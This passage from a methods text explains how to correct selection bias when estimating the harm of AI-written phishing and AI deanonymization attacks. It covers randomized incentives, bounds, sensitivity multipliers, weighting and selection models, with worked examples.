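Fry and colleagues argue that UK Biobank can still show how risk factors relate to disease, because this doesn't require its members to resemble the public. The evidence for this is mixed. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* cites a comparison with 18 other long-term studies that found risk factors had effects in the same direction but of different sizes. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* describes a reanalysis that weighted the members to resemble the people invited. Nearly all the associations it examined between demographic traits were biased, and some changed sign. A harm evaluation that reports only effects or rankings therefore also needs to be checked for selection bias.

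### Randomizing the invitation

Late joiners differ from early ones in many ways, including how often they read their email. Researchers can make a fairer comparison by randomly varying how hard they try to recruit people. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, did this in a survey about work during Norway's first COVID-19 lockdown. Norway's statistics agency drew a random sample of 10,000 adults and invited 92% of them to answer online. The researchers randomly assigned these people a 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they completed the survey.

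Because the offers were assigned at random, the people who received each one were alike on average. If joining had nothing to do with the answers, participants would also have given the same answers on average, whatever their offer. But 7.5% of participants who were offered no prize had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those given the two best offers. The participation rates were 45.7% and 51.6%, respectively.

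These figures also reveal what the extra participants were like. Of every 1,000 people invited without a prize, 457 joined, including about 34 who had applied for benefits. With the best offers, 516 joined, including about 54 who had applied. The better offers therefore brought in 59 more people and about 20 more applicants, so roughly a third of the extra participants had applied. In general, if a share p₀ joins on the poorer offer with an average outcome of y₀, and a share p₁ joins on the better offer with an average of y₁, then

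average among people who join only for the better offer = (p₁y₁ − p₀y₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

The two groups differed even more on job loss. About 3.4% of those who joined without a prize had lost their job or been furloughed, compared with an estimated 32.3% of those who joined only for the better offers. An average over all participants would have hidden most of this difference.

The formula depends on two assumptions. Anyone who would join for the poorer offer must also join for the better one, and the offer must not change the outcome. The second assumption is reasonable for a factual question about benefits, and Dutz and colleagues found that 98% of the answers to that question matched official records. It is riskier in a phishing test, because someone who has just accepted $50 may feel obliged to open any email that arrives. To reduce this risk, researchers could randomly offer people either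 $5 or $50, then tell everyone who joins, before the first email, that they will get $50. Any remaining difference in clicks between the two groups would come mainly from who joined.

The method also needs a lot of people, because it estimates the outcome for the small group who took part only because of the money. The 32.3% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points. The same calculation put the share of this group who had jobs before the lockdown at 102%, which is impossible and shows how noisy such estimates are. A phishing study with a hundred volunteers is too small to use this method.

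#### Changing the default

Participation can depend heavily on whether people must opt in or opt out. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) describes an Australian experiment on linking children's vaccination and hospital records, in which 21% of mothers took part when they had to give permission and 95.6% did when they were included unless they objected. The mothers who gave permission tended to be older, better educated and better paid.

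Changing the default has less effect when people also have to turn up. *Ethical issues in implementation research* reports a similar experiment in an angina study that required a clinic visit. Attendance was 38% in the opt-in group and 50% in the opt-out group, which was in poorer health. A phishing test resembles the Australian case because a person only needs an inbox to take part. A persuasion test requires people to sit down and talk to a chatbot, so changing the default would probably help less.

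#### People who would never join

Even with the best offers and several reminders, 48.4% of the people invited to the Norwegian survey would not have taken part. The experiment contains no information about them, so researchers can only guess by extending the trend from people who joined only when offered money.

That guess would have been badly wrong here. Of those who took part without a prize, 63% had been employed before the lockdown. With the best offers, the rate was about 68%, which seems to suggest that people who stayed away were even more likely to have had jobs. Extending the trend in a straight line gives an employment rate of 77% for the whole population, and a standard economic model gives 83%. The true rate, from official records covering everyone, was 57%, so paying people had increased participation but made the estimate worse.

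Dutz and colleagues suggest that the survey missed two kinds of people. Some saw the invitation but decided it wasn't worth their time, and they tended to have jobs. Others never saw it, and they were less likely to be working. Payments brought in people like the first group, while reminders brought in people like the second. Consistent with this, participants who replied only after the last main reminder had lower earnings and employment than those who replied earlier. Dutz and colleagues' model, which uses both payments and reminders, came closer to the truth than the methods that used payments alone.

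An invitation to a phishing study probably misses both suspicious people who delete it and people who haven't opened their inbox for a month. These groups have little in common, so researchers should randomly vary the payment and the effort they make to reach people, for example by phoning some of them. If higher payment and greater effort both move the click rate in the same direction, a guess about the direction of the bias is more credible, but still unconfirmed.

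### Worst-case bounds

When researchers know nothing about the people who didn't take part, they can still calculate the lowest and highest rates that fit their data. The older volunteers whom Heiding and Lermen tested had a click rate of 11%. If, for illustration, 20 of every 100 people invited had taken part, 2.2 of those 20 would have clicked. The rate among everyone invited would then be 2.2% if none of the other 80 would have clicked, and 82.2% if all of them would have.

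The distance between these bounds always equals the share of people left out, here 80 percentage points, however many volunteers there are. The 11% came from only 108 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%, but allowing for that widens the range only to between 1% and 84%.

Even with bounds this wide, the lower one can settle some questions. If a company claims that its model's phishing emails would fool fewer than one in a hundred of the people invited, the volunteers' results alone are enough to refute it, provided that being in a study didn't make them click more. Heiding and Lermen suspect it made them click less, in which case the lower bound still holds.

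Narrowing the bounds with an assumption that sounds mild can make them exclude the true value. In the Norwegian survey, people who needed a prize to join earned more than those who didn't. If we assume that earnings never fall as people become less willing to take part, average monthly earnings before the lockdown must have been between $5,813 and $8,463. The true average was $3,096. The bounds without this assumption were very wide, but they included that figure.

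### Choosing a multiplier

Between knowing nothing and pretending to know everything, researchers can say how much more or less susceptible the missing people might be. Let a be the rate among participants, p the share who agreed, and k the number of times as likely the others are to be harmed. The rate among everyone invited is then

a × [p + (1 − p) × k]

With an 11% click rate among participants and the assumed agreement rate of 20%, the overall click rate is 11% if the people who declined are just as susceptible as participants (k = 1), 19.8% if they are twice as susceptible, and 28.6% if they are three times as susceptible. The multiplier k can't exceed about 9.1, because at that point everyone who declined would click, which gives the upper bound of 82.2% again.

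The best evidence for choosing a multiplier comes from records that cover both groups. The table adds two comparisons to those above. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* compares the volunteers with census data on people eligible to join, and the review by de Man and colleagues includes a New Zealand register of breast cancer patients. The last column applies each ratio to the 11% click rate, still assuming that 20% agreed.

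| Outcome | Participants | Others | Ratio | 11% would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing clicks, Maryland students | 70% | 46% | 0.7 | 8% |
| Phishing clicks, Norwegian hospital staff | 65% | 53% | 0.8 | 9% |
| Prostate cancer, US veterans | 58% | 69% | 1.2 | 13% |
| Poor health, UK Biobank | 4.4% | 9.3% | 2.1 | 21% |
| Metastatic cancer, New Zealand | 3% | 13% | 4.3 | 40% |

In both phishing studies, the people who didn't respond were less likely to click, so there is no good reason to consider only multipliers above one. But those people had ignored a survey rather than an invitation to a study, and none of them were retired. The medical ratios concern illness, which may have nothing to do with falling for scams. The New Zealand ratio is also unusual because some of the patients recorded as not consenting may never have received the form, and very ill people may be harder to ask.

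A multiplier is easier to defend if it comes from data on the same outcome, with similar people and a similar kind of invitation. Researchers should choose a range of values before they see their results, or they may pick the values that support the conclusion they like. They can also gather their own evidence. Kho and colleagues recommend recording a few key facts about everyone eligible, comparing participants with non-participants during recruitment, and changing the recruitment if the two groups differ. For a phishing study, those facts might include age and whether a person lives alone. Researchers could also ask people who decline to take part just one question, such as whether they have ever lost money to a scam.

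### The value at which the conclusion changes

Readers may not accept any particular multiplier, so it helps to tell them which value would change the conclusion. If T is the rate at which it would change, the critical multiplier is

k = (T/a − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose 20% of the people invited take part (p), 11% of those volunteers click (a), and the conclusion is that fewer than 25% of everyone invited would click (T). The conclusion then fails if the people who declined are more than about 2.6 times as susceptible as the volunteers, which is the critical multiplier. A weaker conclusion, that more than 5% would click, fails only if those who declined are less than a third as susceptible as the volunteers.

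A report could state all of this in a few lines: "Of the people we invited, 20% took part, and 11% of those clicked. If the others are between 0.7 and 3 times as likely to click as participants, the rate for everyone invited is between 8% and 29%. It exceeds 25% only if the others are more than 2.6 times as likely." The report has to include the share who took part, because readers can't redo the calculation without it.

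The same arithmetic shows how fragile a ranking can be. Suppose one model's emails have a click rate 5 percentage points higher than another's among the volunteers. That advantage disappears overall if the other model's click rate is 1.25 points higher among the 80% of people who didn't volunteer (0.2 × 5 = 0.8 × 1.25). The volunteers' results can't rule out such a reversal, though there may be no reason to expect one, and it is less likely if the first model has the advantage among every kind of volunteer.

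### Samples that cannot answer the question

Some samples can't be corrected this way. If researchers recruit through a link on social media, nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. Without that number, researchers can't calculate the agreement rate that the formulas need, and the worst-case bounds run from almost 0% to almost 100%.

The bounds also widen when the claim is about a much larger group than the one invited. The bounds of 2.2% and 82.2% apply only to the members of the two seniors' organizations who received an invitation. The 108 participants are a tiny share of all older Americans, so the bounds for them would be wider. The problem is acute in deanonymization tests. The Hacker News users who had linked their LinkedIn profiles made up 1.1% of the accounts in the pool, and the attack found 54% of them. Without further assumptions, the share of all the accounts that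 it could find is between 0.6% and 99.5%.

No multiplier can correct a sample that people entered because they had already been harmed, such as a set of interviews with scam victims. A sample also cannot be used to measure harm to people it could never have included, such as those who aim to disclose nothing.

The most common, though less obvious, failure is a result that depends on which assumption the researchers prefer. This happens when the critical multiplier falls in the middle of the plausible range, or when the data from late joiners and paid joiners point in opposite directions. Recruiting another thousand volunteers in the same way would not resolve this. The researchers would learn more by randomly selecting 50 of the people who declined and spending the money on persuading as many of them as possible to take part.

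## Correcting an estimate by weighting and extrapolation

Multipliers and bounds describe how far off a result might be. Researchers who know something about the people outside the sample can also try to correct the result. The most common correction is weighting, which counts some subjects more than others so that the sample matches a population on recorded traits.

Researchers first divide the sample into groups, such as age bands, and measure the result in each one. They then average the group results using each group's share of the population at risk instead of its share of the sample. If W_g is the population share of group g and r_g is the result among its sampled members,

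corrected result = sum over groups of W_g × r_g

### Reweighting the film test

In Lermen and colleagues' film test on Reddit users, recall rose steeply with the number of films a user had mentioned in both halves of their split account. The last column of the table shows an invented population with fewer of these shared films per user.

| Films in common | Users in the sample | Share of sample | Recall at 90% precision | Share of invented population |
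|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 48% | 3.1% | 80% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 38% | 8.4% | 15% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 11% | 23.2% | 4% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 2% | 48.1% | 1% |

The four groups' average recall is 8.5%, the published figure, when weighted by the sample's own shares, and 5.1% when weighted by the shares in the last column. The mix matters even more with only the first and last groups. The same attack has a recall of 25.6% on an even mix of the two, but 5.4% on a mix of 95% one-film users and 5% users with ten or more films.

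The sample leaves out users with no film in common, but their recall must be zero. If they made up half of the population and the other half had the recall shown in the last column, the corrected recall would be about 2.6%. Evaluators can rarely infer a missing group's result this easily.

Finding the population shares is a bigger practical problem, because to count the films that two pseudonymous accounts have in common, a researcher would already have to know that the accounts belong to the same person. It would be better to group people by something visible in a single account, such as how many films it mentions, and measure recall for each group.

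### Keeping the threshold fixed

Averaging recall at a fixed precision is also slightly wrong, because the confidence threshold that gives 90% precision depends on who is in the sample. The groups' correct guesses add up to the overall figure, which suggests Lermen and colleagues set one threshold for all users. At that threshold, the attack named about 832 users correctly and 92 wrongly, and made no guess for the other 8,857.

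In the 95-to-5 mix, correct guesses fall to 5.4% of users, but wrong guesses may not fall, and the paper doesn't break them down by group. If wrong guesses were equally common in every group, precision would be about 85%. If they all came from one-film users, it would be about 74%. An attacker who required 90% precision would have to raise the threshold and would find fewer than 5.4% of users. In the even mix, precision would be about 96% under either assumption, so the attacker could lower the threshold and find more than 25.6%.

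To correct the estimate properly, researchers can pick one threshold and reweight each group's shares of correct, wrong and withheld guesses. The corrected precision is the weighted share of correct guesses divided by the weighted share of all guesses made. Researchers can repeat this at other thresholds until the corrected precision is 90%, then report the recall at that threshold.

### Weighting on many traits

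Grouping people stops working when there are many traits. Ten traits with three levels each would make 59,049 groups, most of them empty. Researchers can instead estimate each person's probability of being in the sample, given their traits, and count that person in inverse proportion to it. If q_i is the probability for person i and Y_i is their outcome,

corrected result = sum of (Y_i / q_i) / sum of (1 / q_i)

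Suppose 20% of people under 75 and 2% of people over 75 agree to join a phishing study. Each younger volunteer then counts as five people and each older one as fifty.

Estimating these probabilities requires data on people outside the sample, and *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2022) notes that such data may be limited or missing. Researchers who know only the population totals for each trait can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match the totals for one trait, then the next, and repeats until the weighted sample matches all the totals. Raking for age and education, for instance, doesn't require knowing how many people over 75 have a degree.

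Large weights make results less precise. A common approximation for the effective sample size, meaning the size of an equally informative random sample, is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Suppose 90 of 100 volunteers are under 75, but half the population is 75 or older. Weighting then makes the ten older volunteers represent half the population, which reduces the effective sample size to 36. A click by one older volunteer would raise the corrected rate by five percentage points.

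### The conditions for weighting

Weighting first requires overlap, meaning that each person in the population at risk must resemble someone in the sample who can be counted more heavily. Second, the recorded traits must account for every cause shared by inclusion in the sample and the outcome, so that among people with the same recorded traits, those in the sample are as easy to harm, on average, as those outside it.

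People who hide their identity tend to break both conditions. Someone determined never to reveal their name has no chance of appearing in a sample of accounts that people linked to their own names. Among the rest, more cautious people are both less likely to link an account and harder to identify, and no database records how cautious someone is.

A made-up example illustrates how much error can remain. Half of a forum's users post often, half post rarely, and about 1% of all users link their real names.

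| | Share of linked sample | Found among linked users | Found among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post often | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Post rarely | 10% | 40% | 10% |

The raw estimate is 76%. Weighting by how often people post lowers it to 60%, but the true figure for the whole forum is about 25%, so the correction removes 16 of the about 51 percentage points of bias. The remaining error comes from the difference between the last two columns.

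Weighting can also make an estimate worse. In the study of GPS users on Twitter described earlier, a bias from how much people tweeted partly canceled out a bias from their age and sex. Weighting for age and sex alone would remove only the second bias and move the estimate further from the truth.

Screening can cause a similar problem. Matsuura and colleagues studied an attention check on Mechanical Turk and found that the people who failed it were less likely to have a degree. If a researcher excludes those people and then weights for education, the remaining people without degrees will count more heavily, but they are the ones who read carefully. The sample would match the public on education but leave out the careless people most relevant to phishing.

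### How well weighting has worked

Survey researchers have tested weighting by comparing volunteers with better samples of the public. In *How Well Do My Results Generalize?*, Redmiles, Kross and colleagues asked 480 Mechanical Turk workers and 428 members of a commercial web panel 26 questions about online security and privacy, and compared their answers with those of 3,000 people reached by random telephone dialing. Volunteers remain popular because good samples are expensive. The telephone survey cost about $80,000 and the Mechanical Turk sample $500, according to conference slides by Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek.

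The panel company had selected its members to match the US census closely on age, race, gender and income. Yet their answers differed significantly from the public's on 21 of the 26 questions, compared with 13 for the Mechanical Turk workers. Among the panel members, 15% said they had lost money to an online scam, twice the share in the telephone survey, which is a serious error for a fraud evaluation.

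Redmiles and colleagues then raked the Mechanical Turk answers by age and education, which removed three of the 13 significant differences but created a new one, leaving 11. The share who got security advice from websites fell from 58% to 52%, still far above the public's 21%.

Some of the remaining error seems to come from poor overlap between the samples. Of the Mechanical Turk workers, 99.4% had bought something online, compared with 78% of the telephone sample. Weighting did not bring the figures closer (the workers' rose to 99.6%) because there were very few workers who had never shopped online to count more heavily. Redmiles and colleagues suspect that the main unrecorded cause is internet skill, since even older or less educated Mechanical Turk workers tend to know more about technology than their peers. Selection may not explain every difference, since the telephone survey took place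 about a year earlier and people may answer differently on the phone.

Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, repeated the comparison with 30 questions from a high-quality survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. They recruited 800 people on Mechanical Turk and two samples of 800 on Prolific. To compare two samples on a question, they added up the absolute differences between the shares choosing each answer and halved the total. The result is 0 if both samples have the same distribution of answers and 1 if they have no answers in common.

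| | Mechanical Turk | Prolific, matched on age, sex and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, unadjusted | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| All questions, adjusted | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Knowledge questions, unadjusted | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Knowledge questions, adjusted | 0.22 | 0.17 |

To produce the adjusted figures, Tang and colleagues used raking, kept only people who were under 50 or had some college education, and dropped those who failed to write a sensible answer to an open question. On Mechanical Turk, raking and the age and education limits lowered the overall distance only from 0.29 to 0.28. The distance fell more after they also dropped the 39% who failed the open question, many of whom may have been bots.

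Differences in security knowledge remained hard to correct on both sites. Mechanical Turk workers gave more wrong answers than the public, while Prolific members gave more right ones. On one question, 87% of a Prolific sample answered correctly, compared with 63% of Pew's. If people who know more about security are better at spotting scams, a phishing test on Prolific will probably understate the risk even after weighting, and the same test on Mechanical Turk might overstate it. Pew ran its survey in 2019 and the other surveys date from 2022, so part of the gap may reflect a change over time.

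#### Health volunteers

Weighting worked much better in UK Biobank. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* uses census records to model who joined, starting from 4,820 predictors built from traits such as age, education, health and housing. Weighting lowered the share of members who owned their home from 90% to 75%, compared with 74% of the eligible population. It raised the share in poor health from 4.4% to 8.5%, close to the true 9.3%.

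Weighting also corrected relationships between traits. In the raw data, older members were slightly less likely to report poor health than younger ones, the reverse of the pattern in the census. For relationships between yes-or-no traits, weighting removed 87% of the bias on average.

That figure overstates how well weighting works, because the traits in the test had also been used to build the weights. When the researchers rebuilt the weights without the two traits in each relationship, they removed about 69% of the bias. This is a better guide for a harm evaluation, because a census never records the outcome being measured. However, the omitted traits were things like employment, which other census answers partly predict. Those answers may be much worse at predicting susceptibility to a chatbot's arguments.

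Weighting made the estimates much less precise. The 491,268 members were on average only as informative as a random sample of about 157,000. UK Biobank is large enough to absorb that loss, but a phishing study that began with 108 people would be left with an effective sample of about 34 if it lost the same proportion.

Other health studies suggest that the effect of weighting depends on how people were recruited and what the researchers want to know. *To weight or not to weight?* (2024) reports that weighting lowered the estimated prevalence of the typical diagnosis by 39% in a Michigan health database and by 18% in the US project All of Us, but raised it by 6% in UK Biobank. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (2023) uses different weights, based on 14 traits, and finds that they mostly changed the estimated size of genetic effects,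 not their direction.

Researchers can sometimes detect selection by finding a relationship that can't be real. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* (2025) gives an example. Gene variants outside the sex chromosomes should be equally common in men and women, yet some appear to be linked to sex in data from UK Biobank and the testing company 23andMe, both of which require people to sign up. The link is absent where enrollment is more passive, probably because some variants affect men's and women's willingness to take part differently.

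#### Recording better traits

The surveys and UK Biobank probably differ because health and wealth strongly affect who joins a health study, and the census records both. Age and education are weaker substitutes for internet skill. A phishing evaluator could ask volunteers some of Pew's knowledge questions and weight the volunteers so that their answers match Pew's results. The weights would then partly account for internet skill. To check them, the evaluator could leave a trait with a known population share out of the weighting and see whether the weighted sample matches that share.

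But the reference survey has its own selection bias. Pew lends tablets to people without internet access and gives more weight to groups that rarely respond, but as Undark (2024) notes, a poll still contains only people willing to answer it. Weighting volunteers to match a poll can't make them resemble people who would neither volunteer nor answer the poll.

### Carrying a treatment effect to other people

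Weighting can also carry a treatment effect from one population to another. Researchers compare the treated and untreated people within each group, then average the differences by the new population's shares:

effect elsewhere = sum over groups of W_g × (treated result in g − untreated result in g)

Suppose AI-written emails raise the click rate by 15 points among people who use email daily and by 5 points among those who rarely do. If 80% of the volunteers use email daily, the study's estimate will be 13 points. In a population where only 40% do, the effect is 9 points.

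Only traits that change the size of the effect matter here, but they may not be obvious. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) argue that the effect of defaults, options that apply unless people choose otherwise, can depend on a trait such as social and economic status. If the original study didn't record that trait, its result may not hold elsewhere. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* therefore recommends identifying and measuring such traits when designing a study.

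In an influential 2010 paper, Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart weighted the 1,156 patients in an HIV treatment trial to resemble everyone in the United States who became infected in 2006. The treatment still worked, but its estimated effect was about 12% weaker than in the unweighted trial. The calculation assumed that they had recorded the traits that affected both who entered the trial and how well the treatment worked.

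Issa Dahabreh and colleagues have since developed methods that combine weights with a model predicting each person's outcome from their traits. If the conditions for carrying over the effect hold, the combined estimate is accurate in large samples when either the weights or the outcome model is right. The methods can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded.

Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed a more general method. Researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each place where the two populations may differ. They then apply mathematical rules to determine whether the available data are enough to calculate the effect in the new population and, if so, to derive the formula. The result depends on the accuracy of the diagram. If researchers forget that lonely people are both less likely to join a trial and easier for a chatbot to manipulate, for example, their formula will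 leave out loneliness.

Matching the participants to the public is also not enough. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* states that a finding carries over if the subjects, treatments, contexts and outcome measures are the same in both settings. Most of its 15 repeated experiments gave similar results on convenience samples and random samples of the public, in line with Coppock and colleagues' larger comparison. But weighting a study of five-minute chats can't show the effects of five months of chats, even if its participants match the public perfectly.

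### Modeling the decision to take part

Weighting fails when an unrecorded trait affects both who is included and the outcome. The economist James Heckman developed a method for this situation in the 1970s, partly to estimate what women could earn when researchers could see wages only for those who had jobs.

Heckman's idea was to model the decision to take part together with the outcome. In the simplest version, willingness to join and the outcome both follow a bell curve and may be correlated. The average among participants is then

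participants' average = μ + k × λ

where μ is the average for the whole population and k measures how strongly willingness to join goes with the outcome. The term λ depends only on the share who join. It is about 1.4 when 20% do, 0.8 when half do, and 0 when everyone does.

To estimate μ and k separately, researchers need something that affects whether people join but doesn't affect their outcome. A randomly assigned payment can serve. Suppose researchers score people's susceptibility to scams from 0 to 100. When they offer $5, 20% join and average 40 points. When they offer $50, half join and average 46. That gives two equations:

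40 = μ + 1.4k

46 = μ + 0.8k

The solution is k = −10 and μ = 54. Under this model, reluctant people are more susceptible, and the population average is higher than either group's.

In a small study, the better-paid group could easily have averaged 43 instead of 46 by chance, which would have lowered the estimate from 54 to 47. The estimate also assumes a bell curve, which we can't check for people who never join. The people who joined only for the larger payment must have averaged 50. If everyone who stayed away resembled them, the population average would be 48, and we can't determine from the two groups' results whether 48 or 54 is closer to the true average.

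Without something like the payment, the method can separate selection from ordinary differences between people only by the exact shape of λ's curve. That curve is close to a straight line over much of its range, so a small error in the assumed shape can produce a large error in the estimate. Even a random payment doesn't guarantee a better estimate. In the Norwegian survey described earlier, corrections based on payments alone moved the estimated employment rate further from the truth.

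For deanonymization, it is hard to think of anything that affects whether people link their real names but is otherwise unrelated to how identifiable they are. A forum could randomly prompt half of its new users to add a LinkedIn link, but those who added one might then write more openly, in which case the prompt would also affect how identifiable they are.

### Predicting results in a larger population

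Deanonymization tests also have to account for the number of candidate accounts. Researchers may search for someone among 10,000 accounts, while a real attacker has to search among millions, where many more people fit the same description.

Luc Rocher and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this in 2019. They use a sample to model how traits such as age, occupation and postcode occur together, which lets them estimate how common a combination is even if it appears only once in the sample. If each person has probability p of fitting a description, and an attacker picks at random from everyone in a population of n who fits it, including the target, the chance of picking the right person is

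[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / (n × p)

| People in the population | Description fits one in a million | Description fits one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | 10% | 0.1% |

With enough traits, p becomes so small that even a large population offers little protection against identification. Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic traits would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

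That method needs a list of traits, which an attack on free text doesn't provide. In 2025, Rocher and colleagues introduced a more general model with two parameters. Researchers run an identification method on small populations, fit the parameters to its success rates, and use the fitted model to predict its success in much larger populations.

Lermen and colleagues used a simpler extrapolation in their test matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. They measured recall at 90% precision with different numbers of candidate accounts and fitted a straight line to the results:

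recall (in percent) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in candidates therefore lowers recall by about nine points. Measured recall was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000, and the line predicts 45% with a million and 27% with 100 million. The last prediction is for more than a thousand times as many candidates as the largest test. For a weaker version of the attack, the same kind of line predicts negative recall before 10 million candidates, so a straight line can't be right at every size. Rocher's approach has a better theoretical basis because it models how look-alikes accumulate as the population grows.

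Neither approach corrects for who was in the sample. In the table above, an open person might fit the first column and a guarded person the second, because the less someone reveals, the more people match their description. A test that includes only open people can accurately predict how they would fare among 10 million others, but it doesn't show how guarded people would fare. The Hacker News test has the same limitation. Adding candidates makes the search harder, but the targets are still the same 987 people, all of whom had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles.
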